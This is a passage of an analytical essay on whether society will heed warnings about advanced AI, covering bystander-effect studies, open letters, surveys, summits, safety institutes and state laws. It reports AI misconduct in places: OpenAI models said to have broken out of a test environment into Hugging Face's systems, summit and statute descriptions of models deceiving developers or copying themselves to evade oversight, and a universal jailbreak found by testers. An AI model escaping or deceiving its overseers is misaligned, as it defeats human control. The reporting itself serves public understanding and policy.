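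Latané and Darley found evidence that being with other people can suppress a response to danger. They did not sound an alarm in their waiting room, so Yudkowsky's explanation of how an alarm helps is his own inference.

### Later experiments and real street fights

Other experiments suggest that embarrassment is only one of several reasons bystanders hold back. EBSCO's reference article *Bystander intervention and social psychology* lists three: audience inhibition (the fear of being judged), social influence (taking cues from others), and diffusion of responsibility (the feeling that somebody else will deal with the problem).

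Darley and Latané isolated the last of these in another experiment, with 72 students at New York University. Each student sat alone in a small room, believing they were in a discussion with people in other rooms, one of whom then seemed to have a seizure. The student could not talk to the other listeners or find out what they were doing, so their calm could not mislead anyone. All the students who believed nobody else was listening eventually sought help, compared with only 62% of those who believed four others were listening. A fire alarm would not have solved this problem, because neighbours who all know that a house is burning can each assume that another has called the fire brigade.

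Latané and Steve Nida's 1981 review covered 56 studies and about 6,000 people, according to FORRT's *Bystander Effect*, a chapter in an open textbook. The review also compared the chance that somebody in a group would help with the chance that a person alone would. Groups did worse than individuals when bystanders could see and hear one another. When they could not, groups did about as well, and a later recalculation gave them a small advantage. This fits the smoke experiment. Diffusion of responsibility makes each person less likely to act, but having more people present can make up for that. Groups do worse when their members can also watch one another stay calm.

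Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined 105 effect sizes from studies of more than 7,700 people. They found that the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations on average, a small to moderate effect and much smaller than the one in the smoke experiment. The effect was weaker when people saw the situation as dangerous, and when the other bystanders were ordinary participants rather than passive actors, or acquaintances rather than strangers. Fischer and colleagues suggested that people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly, and so are more willing to help.

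An earlier experiment by Fischer, reported in The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, shows how large this difference can be. Participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small and thin, 50% of participants who were alone went to help her, compared with 6% of those who had company. When he was large and brutal, the rates were 44% and 40%.

Experimenters can't stage serious violence, so Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019) used security camera footage in *Would I Be Helped?*. They started with 1,225 clips from Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster in England, and kept 219 that clearly showed a public conflict before the police arrived. The conflicts ranged from mild arguments to serious assaults. Coders counted bystanders as helping if they tried to calm the conflict, for instance by gesturing, holding an aggressor back or consoling a victim.

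At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of the conflicts. The rate did not differ significantly between countries, although people in Cape Town feel much less safe in public. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds that somebody would help by about 1.1 (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.18). At that rate, ten more would multiply the odds by about 2.6.

These results do not contradict the smoke experiment, because Philpot and colleagues measured whether a victim got any help at all, including mild forms of it. On average, 16.3 bystanders were present and 3.8 intervened, so about three-quarters did nothing that counted as help. A fight is also easier to recognise as an emergency than the ambiguous stream of smoke Latané and Darley chose.

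For AI, the share of people who act matters more than whether anyone does. One person can report smoke for a whole building, and two or three can break up a drunken fight. But if Yudkowsky was right that restraint by a few developers only buys time, one cautious company cannot protect everyone. The field also didn't lack a first person to speak up, since Yudkowsky and others had done so for years.

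### Grace's objection

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, led the survey of machine learning researchers that Yudkowsky cited in his essay. Grace (2021) tentatively accepted that shame about looking afraid makes people less cautious in public. But she disputed that fire alarms remove this shame, and doubted that people need one sudden signal before they act.

Her first evidence came from literal fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a participant surrounded by actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was also ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, and moved readily when a person in a safety vest told them to leave. She also cited a 1979 fire at a Woolworths shop that killed ten people, all of them in the restaurant. Some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals or pay first, though she was unsure how well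 the evidence supported that explanation.

The films are demonstrations, and the first is a poor test of Yudkowsky's theory. By ignoring the alarm, the actors signal to the participant that it isn't serious, so the bell never creates the common knowledge he described. Grace's objection to the idea itself is stronger. Common knowledge requires each person to be sure how everyone else will interpret the signal. People who know that others often ignore alarms can't get that certainty from a bell, yet many of them still leave.

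Grace proposed several other reasons why people leave when a fire alarm sounds. The alarm wakes sleeping people, alerts those who cannot see the fire, and makes an unbearable noise. In schools and student residences, it also means that an authority wants everyone outside, so students can leave to avoid trouble without seeming frightened. It also gives nervous people something to point to besides their own judgement. Grace thought people worried about AI already had something to point to, because they could mention GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, instead of a private feeling of dread.

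Most of these aids can work gradually. Grace therefore expected concern to spread through "the normal dance of accumulating evidence and escalating discussion", with a few brave people accepting embarrassment early. For example, one person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another agrees, and a third goes to look. She thought shame would slow this process but not stop it.

In her historical examples, people took precautions without a single agreed signal. A few scientists worried about experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and concern grew until researchers met at Asilomar in California to discuss it, although some colleagues kept objecting until the end. Concern about the ozone layer also began with a few people. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported that the evidence strongly supported their hypothesis, and several countries then banned the chemicals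 responsible.

These cases count against the idea that institutions cannot act until an alarm sounds. They are weaker evidence that institutions usually respond in time, because Grace picked them from memory, and dangers that everybody neglected are harder to recall. She conceded that the normal process did not look "obviously up to the challenge" of AI. One reader replied that if real alarms are rare, that is bad news, because people then face most dangers without any means of coordinating. On this reading, Grace and Yudkowsky agree that no natural alarm is coming but disagree about how well people manage without one.

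Grace also observed that people build fire alarms. They decide in advance how much smoke should set off the alarm and what everyone must do when it rings, when making the rule does not look like panic. She thought a public warning from someone like Stephen Hawking was more like an alarm than any technical result was, because an eminent person had taken responsibility for the judgement. The same reasoning applies to a safety policy that a company writes before its models reach the capabilities it describes, though managers may not follow the policy when the time comes.

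### From strangers in a room to ministries and companies

The students in the smoke experiment had six minutes to respond, while ministries and companies have had years to commission studies, hire experts and change their minds. The students' behaviour is therefore weak evidence about what an organisation will do over a decade, and the gradual process Grace describes needs more time than Latané and Darley allowed.

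Officials and researchers also know one another, which might help, since Fischer and colleagues found a weaker effect among people who were not strangers. But a scientist who predicts a catastrophe too early has to live with the reputation, whereas a student who embarrasses himself in a waiting room may never see the others again. The closest match to the student sitting beside two calm actors is a junior AI researcher who sees famous colleagues dismiss the danger. The Center for AI Safety hoped its 2023 statement would make it easier to voice concern.

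Some organisations employ people to look for danger, but nobody in the smoke experiment had that job. Safety researchers are paid to report problems, so doing so need not embarrass anyone, and it is clear whose responsibility it is to look. But they seldom have the power to stop a project, and their colleagues may worry less because they assume the safety team is handling the problem. The bystander experiments did not test how giving someone this job affects the response to danger.

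The largest difference between the experiments and AI development is what people risk by acting. A student who reported the smoke risked only a moment of embarrassment, whereas a developer that stops training a model may lose revenue and fall behind its rivals, even if everybody agrees that the danger is real. Common knowledge of the danger could help rivals negotiate a joint halt, but each would still need assurance that the others were complying. Bystander research explains why people hesitate to say that something is wrong, but it is much less useful for explaining why a company would carry on after everyone has said so.

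The bystander research gives moderate support to the claim that scientists and officials will keep dismissing the danger of AI as long as the signs are ambiguous and respected people seem calm. It gives weaker support to the claim that no agreed signal will come before AGI, because Latané and Darley made their smoke ambiguous on purpose, and their results cannot show that evidence about AI must stay ambiguous.

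The experiments give less support to the claim that incidents change little, because the findings on dangerous emergencies suggest that people respond more readily once a threat is unmistakable. Still, officials reading about an AI accident may react less strongly than someone who witnesses an assault. The claims that developers will press on and that any response will be inadequate depend on competition between companies and the difficulty of controlling advanced AI, which bystander experiments don't measure.

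## Public statements and opinion surveys since 2023

Yudkowsky expected researchers to keep quiet about catastrophe for fear of looking foolish. The warnings prominent people have signed since 2023, and surveys of researchers and the public, can test that prediction, but they cannot show what anyone will do about the danger.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute asked in its letter of March 2023 for the six-month pause to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer. If the companies did not act quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, overseen by independent auditors, that would make any system following them safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". A week later, the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) stressed that the letter did not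 ask for a ban on all AI research or on products already on the market.

People could sign for reasons other than fear of extinction, because the letter also raised propaganda, the loss of fulfilling jobs and the power of "unelected tech leaders". To show that restraint was possible, the organisers listed technologies that society had already paused, including human cloning and gain-of-function research. A year earlier, Soares had used gain-of-function research to argue that governments do not learn from disasters. The United States suspended funding for some of this research in 2014 and lifted the suspension in 2017, which gives both arguments some support.

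Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) reported that Silicon Valley did not heed the call for a pause. Elon Musk, the best-known signatory, launched xAI in July 2023 to compete with OpenAI. His signature was a poor guide to what he would do next, though he broke no promise, because the organisers had asked for a pause that included everyone and no such pause took place.

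### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety asked for much less in its May 2023 statement. The statement begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and names pandemics and nuclear war as risks of similar rank. It does not mention a pause, a regulator or a date.

The first five signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Other signatories include Bill Gates, the US congressman Ted Lieu, and professors at Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Center for AI Safety confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, and noted that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, had both signed.

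It also noted that nobody from Meta's leadership had signed. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, did not sign, according to DW. Executives from Microsoft and Google signed, including Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, but the two companies' chief executives did not.

Yudkowsky predicted in 2017 that prestigious heads of major research groups would still be mocking worries about AI risk shortly before the end. LeCun fits that description. According to *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), a report by TVW, Washington state's public affairs broadcaster, he still thinks the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown and regards centralised control of AI as the biggest danger. But by mid-2023 most of his peers at the leading laboratories had signed the statement on AI extinction risk, including Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shane Legg, a co-founder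 of DeepMind. If the test is what most leaders of the field say in public, Yudkowsky's prediction failed within six years.

The statement also works against the mechanism he proposed. In Latané and Darley's waiting room, each student took the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong. A public list of names interrupts that process, because a junior researcher who had been worrying alone can see that Hinton worries too, and that everyone else can see it. *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs, Top Academics*, the organisers' announcement to the AI safety community, gives this as the purpose, saying they hoped to move the subject further into the "overton window", the range of opinions people can voice without seeming extreme.

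The organisers kept the text to one sentence so that people who disagreed about much else could still sign it. But the sentence was vague, so a signature shows little about what the signer believes. Bruce Schneier, a security expert who signed, later said he had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, not on the word "extinction".

Some of the embarrassment remained. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years helping train models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. He wrote that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Outsiders cannot check what Coxon heard in private. If he is right, company leaders now feel free to call extinction a risk, but not to admit how likely or how near they think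 it is.

### Later letters and the return of attention

In May 2024 a group of experts published a paper in *Science* on managing extreme AI risks. A University of Oxford press release, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), quotes one of them, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. He wanted strict government regulation, "not voluntary codes of conduct written by industry", and complained that sandwich shops face more rules than AI companies. Russell had signed the extinction statement a year earlier. He and his colleagues could now speak openly about AI risk, but they did not think that governments had responded.

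The Future of Life Institute went further on 22 October 2025 by calling for a conditional ban on superintelligence. More than 700 people had signed at the launch, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). The total had passed 50,000 by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, and has since more than doubled.

The signatories had much more varied backgrounds than those in 2023. They included former Trump aide Steve Bannon, Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Prince Harry, as Hardin (2026) reported in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The institute's announcement did not name the head of any frontier developer. Some supporters interpreted the text as milder than its headline. Russell, for example, described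 it as a requirement for adequate safety measures rather than a ban or moratorium "in the usual sense".

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world lacks the tools to deliberately slow AI development across the industry, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to create them. They were especially worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control.

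The open letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 five days later, according to Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI. The signers included Amodei and several of his co-founders at Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta, whose leaders had not signed in 2023. OpenAI also endorsed the idea as a company, in a response that thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints.

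The letter does not call for an immediate slowdown. "They don't want a pause," Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Wildeford, who had spoken to many of the signers, thought they wanted the option of slowing later with a third party's support.

| Date | Document | What the signers wanted | Signatures |
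|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause letter | An immediate halt of at least six months to training beyond GPT-4 | 31,810 |
| May 2023 | Extinction statement | Global priority for reducing extinction risk, with no particular step | Hundreds at launch |
| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | A prohibition until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | 134,015 |
| July 2026 | Pacing the Frontier | Government help to build the means of slowing down later | 1,324 by 2 August |

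Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the 2023 statement, and Amodei also signed the 2026 letter. Neither document required their companies to do anything on the day of signing. None of the three signed the two documents that called for a stop. One would expect this pattern if companies agreed to warnings only when the warnings required nothing of them. A kinder explanation is that executives who expect rivals to overtake any company that halts alone would reject a pause letter but still want the means to enforce a joint slowdown.

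Still, the 2026 letter shows that opinion inside the industry has shifted. In 2023 most of the pressure to slow down came from outside the leading companies. In 2026 more than a thousand of their staff wanted to make a slowdown possible, and by September Amodei and Altman were also arguing for a slower pace. The letter followed the disclosure that OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is therefore hard to say how much of the shift came from three years of argument and how much from alarm over the incident.

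Public attention seems to have come in bursts. The pause letter had more than 30,000 signatures by its first anniversary, according to Aguirre's *The Pause Letter* (2024), so fewer than 2,000 people have signed it since. The superintelligence statement set off a second burst in late 2025, and a third began in the summer of 2026. In early October, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, observed that industry experts had been warning of the dangers almost every day in recent weeks. Signature totals are a rough measure of attention, since they also depend on how hard the organisers campaign.

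The warnings of 2026 were also more specific than those of 2023. In March, Bengio told Canada's House of Commons that models able to evade human control were "on the horizon". In September, Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", though he insisted that nobody knows how to estimate it. Paul Christiano, who in 2022 had doubted that experts would agree about the danger in time, now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

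### What AI researchers answer when asked

Open letters attract people who already agree with them. To learn what the rest of the field thinks, Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed machine learning researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, keeping most of the questions the same so they could compare the answers.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. In one question, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who answered it, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question. The mean is much higher because some respondents gave very large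 estimates.

AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. It invited 19,874 researchers who had published at six venues, and 2,052 replied. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses. The median answer to the same question had doubled to 10%, and the mean had risen to 18.3%.

Opinion changed less than the doubling of the median suggests. The mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from one popular answer to the next when only a few people change their minds. Across three versions of the question in 2024, 51% of respondents gave an answer of at least 10%. If two in every hundred had instead answered below 10%, the median would have fallen below 10% too.

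Campaigners also quote the result loosely. On TVW in 2026, Aaron Scher of MIRI described the median view as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all" if people keep building it. The question also covers a future in which people survive but permanently lose power, so someone who answered 10% may have thought that outcome more likely than extinction.

Critics have also faulted the question itself. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that its framing promotes the idea of an existential threat. Grace replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, suggesting that her team's terse write-up of the 2022 survey had caused some of the misunderstandings. The critics have a point about suggestion, since people who have never considered a possibility may feel obliged to give it a few per cent when asked. This casts more doubt on the exact figure than on the trend,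 because the wording stayed the same between 2023 and 2024.

A further problem is that only about one in ten of the invited researchers replied, and people who worry about AI may be more willing to fill in a survey about its future. Self-selection can have a large effect. Before a Harvard University event on existential risk from AI, the audience gave a mean answer of 50.5% to an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. The survey team also thought it had probably reached too few people at frontier companies, which publish less at these venues than they used to. Nobody knows whether that raises or lowers the average.

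In his 2017 essay, Yudkowsky noted that researchers gave much later dates for machines taking over every occupation than for machines doing every task, and he blamed social pressure. The gap persisted in 2024, when respondents gave even odds of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but put the date for every occupation at 2098. The survey report does not fully explain the difference. The date for every task had moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024.

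Researchers who think a danger is real do not necessarily consider it their main concern. When the team asked about worrying scenarios for the next thirty years, 83% of respondents expressed substantial or extreme concern about AI making false information easier to spread, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. In a different survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio also reported, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when answering in their own words. These results are compatible with the AI Impacts figures, because a person can take a 10% risk seriously and still worry more about something more certain.

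Worry about AI has not produced agreement on policy either. In the 2024 survey, 34% of respondents said a faster global pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34% said a slower one and 29% said the current one. Support for a much slower pace had grown from 5% to 9%. Far more respondents, 72%, wanted more safety research, perhaps because most of them would lose nothing by it.

Smaller or differently designed surveys also found concern about AI without agreement on what to worry about. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AI systems that improve themselves. About 30% thought it very plausible that such a system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% thought it somewhat plausible, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Nearly half still expected AI to be good for humanity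 in the long run.

In late 2025, MIT researchers ran a larger panel of 272 experts, who rated risks anonymously over three rounds and could revise their answers after seeing one another's reasons. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reported that the panel judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The panel counted any loss above $100 billion as a catastrophe, so a severe enough cyberattack might qualify. An earlier tournament by the Forecasting Research Institute produced an estimate of about 3% for the chance of extinction from AI this century. These numbers measure different things, although news reports often place them side by side.

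### What the public thinks, and how much it matters to them

Polls from 2026 show that most Americans were uneasy about AI. In late September the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. Roughly eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control was an extremely or very important task for the government. Earlier that month, most Americans told pollsters they worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they wanted to slow development rather than stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

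In a Russian online poll of 1,800 adults in November 2026, 18% called fears of losing control of AI definitely justified, 41% somewhat justified and 31% exaggerated, according to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ*. Older Russians worried most, but in the American poll adults under 30 were more concerned than those over 60, so age alone does not explain who is concerned.

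Some of the most striking figures come from advocacy groups and warrant more caution. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a national poll with its superintelligence statement. The poll found that 64% supported holding back superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported continuing unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His figure counts everyone who did not choose the unregulated option as an opponent of the race, including anyone undecided. The AI Policy Institute, another advocacy group, found that 83% of Americans wanted to regulate AI or slow its development, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*. Regulating and slowing down are different policies, and the combined figure does not show how many people wanted each.

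These results don't measure how much AI matters to voters when they choose a candidate. In the Associated Press poll, people rated the importance of several goals for AI policy, and could call them all extremely important. Protecting workers scored about as highly as human control. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who took part, mentioned the film *Terminator* but said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. Politicians know that people who rate AI control as extremely important may still vote on petrol prices.

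The poll also suggests why politicians might not act. About four in ten Americans trusted neither major party on AI, and nearly two in ten trusted both equally, so neither party has an obvious reputation to defend. Trump opposed slowing down even though 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI. A government can ignore majority opinion for a long time if few of the people who hold it would change their vote over the issue.

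Some critics believe the warnings do harm by drawing attention away from problems that AI already causes. *Scientific American* said "speculative future scenarios" were crowding out subjects such as discrimination, privacy and labour rights. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, had anticipated this objection in 2023, arguing that governments should deal with immediate harms and the threat to human existence together.

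Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested the objection in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, highlighted its present harms or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about it but did not reduce concern about present harms, which remained the greater worry.

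This is good evidence that ordinary people don't have a fixed amount of worry about AI, where more of one fear means less of another. The finding may not apply to institutions, because a parliamentary committee has a limited number of hearings and a newspaper has limited space, while participants reading headlines face no such limit.

### The charge that the warnings were hype

On the day the extinction statement was published, the Los Angeles Times suggested that it might be a marketing ploy. The suspicion was reasonable, because three of the most prominent signatories ran companies that sold AI, and a chief executive gives up very little by supporting a "global priority" that no law defines.

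But the charge explains the behaviour of some signatories much better than others. Hinton was an emeritus professor by then, Bengio and Russell were academics, and the textbook authors and the Chinese professors had no chatbot to promote. Publicity does not explain the AI Impacts results either, since a researcher gains no customers by privately giving a 10% chance of disaster in a questionnaire. Most of the respondents probably did not work at frontier companies.

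Coxon's resignation also provides some evidence that the warnings were not a sales technique. If they were, executives would sound alarmed in public and relaxed in private. But Coxon, who had worked at two of the companies, wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt," and said the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He is one witness, and he left because he disapproved of both employers, but he gave up a job at Anthropic to speak.

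A chief executive may truly fear extinction and also notice that saying so makes the company sound formidable. Hype is therefore a weak explanation for why experts spoke up, but rejecting it proves nothing about what companies did afterwards. Coxon thought many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed the stakes. He wrote that people at Anthropic understood them well but were trapped in a race to reach superintelligence first.

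## What governments did

In May 2024, Stuart Russell complained that sandwich shops face more rules than AI companies. Governments had by then held one summit on AI risk and were about to hold another. By December 2026, the European Union and several American states had laws covering the most capable models. The US federal government still had none, although a newly elected Congress was about to consider the issue.

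### Four summits

The host governments gave the AI summit a different name each time. It was the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley in 2023, the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in 2026.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments gave their plainest description of how people might lose control of AI. The Bletchley declaration had referred vaguely to "unintended issues of control". In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union wrote that a model might evade human oversight by getting round its safeguards, by deceiving or manipulating people, or by copying and adapting itself without permission. They ranked this as a severe risk, alongside help with chemical and biological weapons. They also hoped to propose, before the next summit, thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe unless its developer reduced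 them. China had signed the Bletchley declaration but did not sign the ministers' statement. Sixteen companies separately promised in Seoul to publish safety policies.

The Paris statement contained no thresholds. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a text that dealt mainly with access to AI, jobs, energy use and the integrity of information, and did not mention catastrophe. The United States and Britain refused to sign. The US vice-president, JD Vance, told the delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The British government had almost the opposite complaint, that the text did too little on global governance and national security.

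In New Delhi, 86 countries and two international organisations signed a declaration with no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps*. The declaration presents safety as a means of "building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits". It lists seven "pillars", most of which concern growth, science, skills and access. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the signatories included the United States, Britain, the European Union, China, Russia and Iran. Three times as many countries signed as at Bletchley, probably because the text contained no obligations and nothing alarming.

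These texts lend support to the prediction that governments would lose interest, though a summit declaration mostly reflects what its host wants to talk about. But the scientific report on the risks of advanced AI that governments backed at Bletchley continued after the summit. Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and its first full edition, in January 2025, included loss of control. International meetings also continued outside the summit series. In a discussion published by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) noted that the United Nations' forum on AI was making progress in the summer of 2026.

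### The safety institutes

The British AI safety institute started with more money than its American counterpart. The taskforce it grew out of had £100 million, and in 2023 ministers promised to maintain the institute's annual funding for the rest of the decade if it could show a continuing need. By 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year. The US institute, which the Commerce Department set up inside its standards agency, NIST, got up to $10 million from Congress for 2024.

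Neither institute could stop a release or compel a company to hand over a model. They relied on agreements with developers, which came slowly at first. Politico reported in April 2024, five months after the deal at Bletchley, that most of the leading companies had not yet let the British institute test a model before release. Access then improved. Anthropic gave the British testers its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model before releasing it that June, and in August OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US institute access to major new models before and after release. By the end of the year the two institutes had published joint tests of a model from each company.

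Findings by government testers have led to changes in AI products. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that American testers had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user. An attacker could combine the flaws to take over the user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Anthropic reported at the same time that government testers had found a universal jailbreak, a single method of defeating a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. It was serious enough that Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards.

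These are real improvements, and the companies had missed the flaws themselves. Still, the companies chose which findings to describe, and neither said it had postponed a release because of one. The flaws also concerned hackers and other people misusing a model, so finding them does not show whether a government tester could catch a model that was deceiving its own developer, which is the case Bostrom worried about.

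In 2025 the British and US governments both removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February, and ministers said it would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not bias or freedom of speech. The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He told the center to make voluntary agreements with developers and assess foreign models.

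The new names reflect political fashion, but they describe the work poorly. The British institute kept studying loss of control, and in July 2025 it launched a fund of about £15 million for alignment research. In the United States, President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. With this order, his administration returned to the idea that governments had agreed on at Bletchley, which was also voluntary.

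### Federal orders from Biden to Trump

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the first US government action to require anything specific of frontier developers. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industry. Companies already tested their models for dangerous abilities, and the order added a duty to report to the government. It did not restrict what they could train or sell. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but had not finished it when Trump rescinded the order four months later.

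The Trump administration then tried to limit state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an order telling the attorney general to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge those laws, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, voted to seek comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state laws.

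The order, the legislative proposals and the draft statement lacked the force of a statute and could not repeal state laws, but they show that the administration was working to prevent regulation. That is worse for safety advocates than indifference. The Justice Department had joined a challenge to Colorado's AI law. In May 2026 the state replaced that law with a version that, according to EPIC, a privacy group, removed many safety and testing requirements.

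### What state and European laws require

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that was much stricter than the law the state has now. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down completely, hire outside auditors every year, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for something risky.

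After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for "workable guardrails", and their report led to SB 53, according to Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*. Newsom signed it in September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and to follow it. An official analysis by the California Assembly defined such risks as those that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and stated that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". A developer could therefore comply by publishing and following a weak framework.

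The leading companies already did most of this. Maginative pointed out that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic regularly published safety reports, though they sometimes fell behind on their own promises. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) advised that a developer would comply with the transparency duty if its existing model reports contained the required information.

Three duties did go beyond common practice:

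- Developers must report critical incidents to the state within 15 days. The law counts some cases in which a model deceives its developer in order to escape monitoring.
- Large developers must send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months.
- A false statement about catastrophic risk, or a breach of the company's own framework, can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

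The reports on internal use matter most for the pessimists' argument, because a company's most capable model may be most dangerous before anyone outside can buy it. In the basement scenario that Yudkowsky described in 2011, nobody outside knew what the team was building. Under SB 53, a state official would at least receive a quarterly summary of the risks the company had noticed. The fine is a weaker measure, because a company with billions of dollars in revenue could pay it without changing its plans.

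Critics of SB 53 agree that it is hard to enforce. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quoted Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough". Supporters see the law's modest demands as an advantage. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report by a group of experts for the Carnegie Endowment, argued that rules written too early may entrench bad policy while waiting may leave society exposed, and that SB 53 eases this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. The report still concluded that California must strengthen its evaluations and prepare for recursive self-improvement. Some of the people who worked on it have since joined Anthropic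 or OpenAI.

New York and Illinois followed California's model and added to it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois will require annual independent audits of compliance from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's summary of the new rules. The Illinois audit probably changes more than any other requirement American states have enacted for frontier developers, because someone outside the company must check whether it kept its promises.

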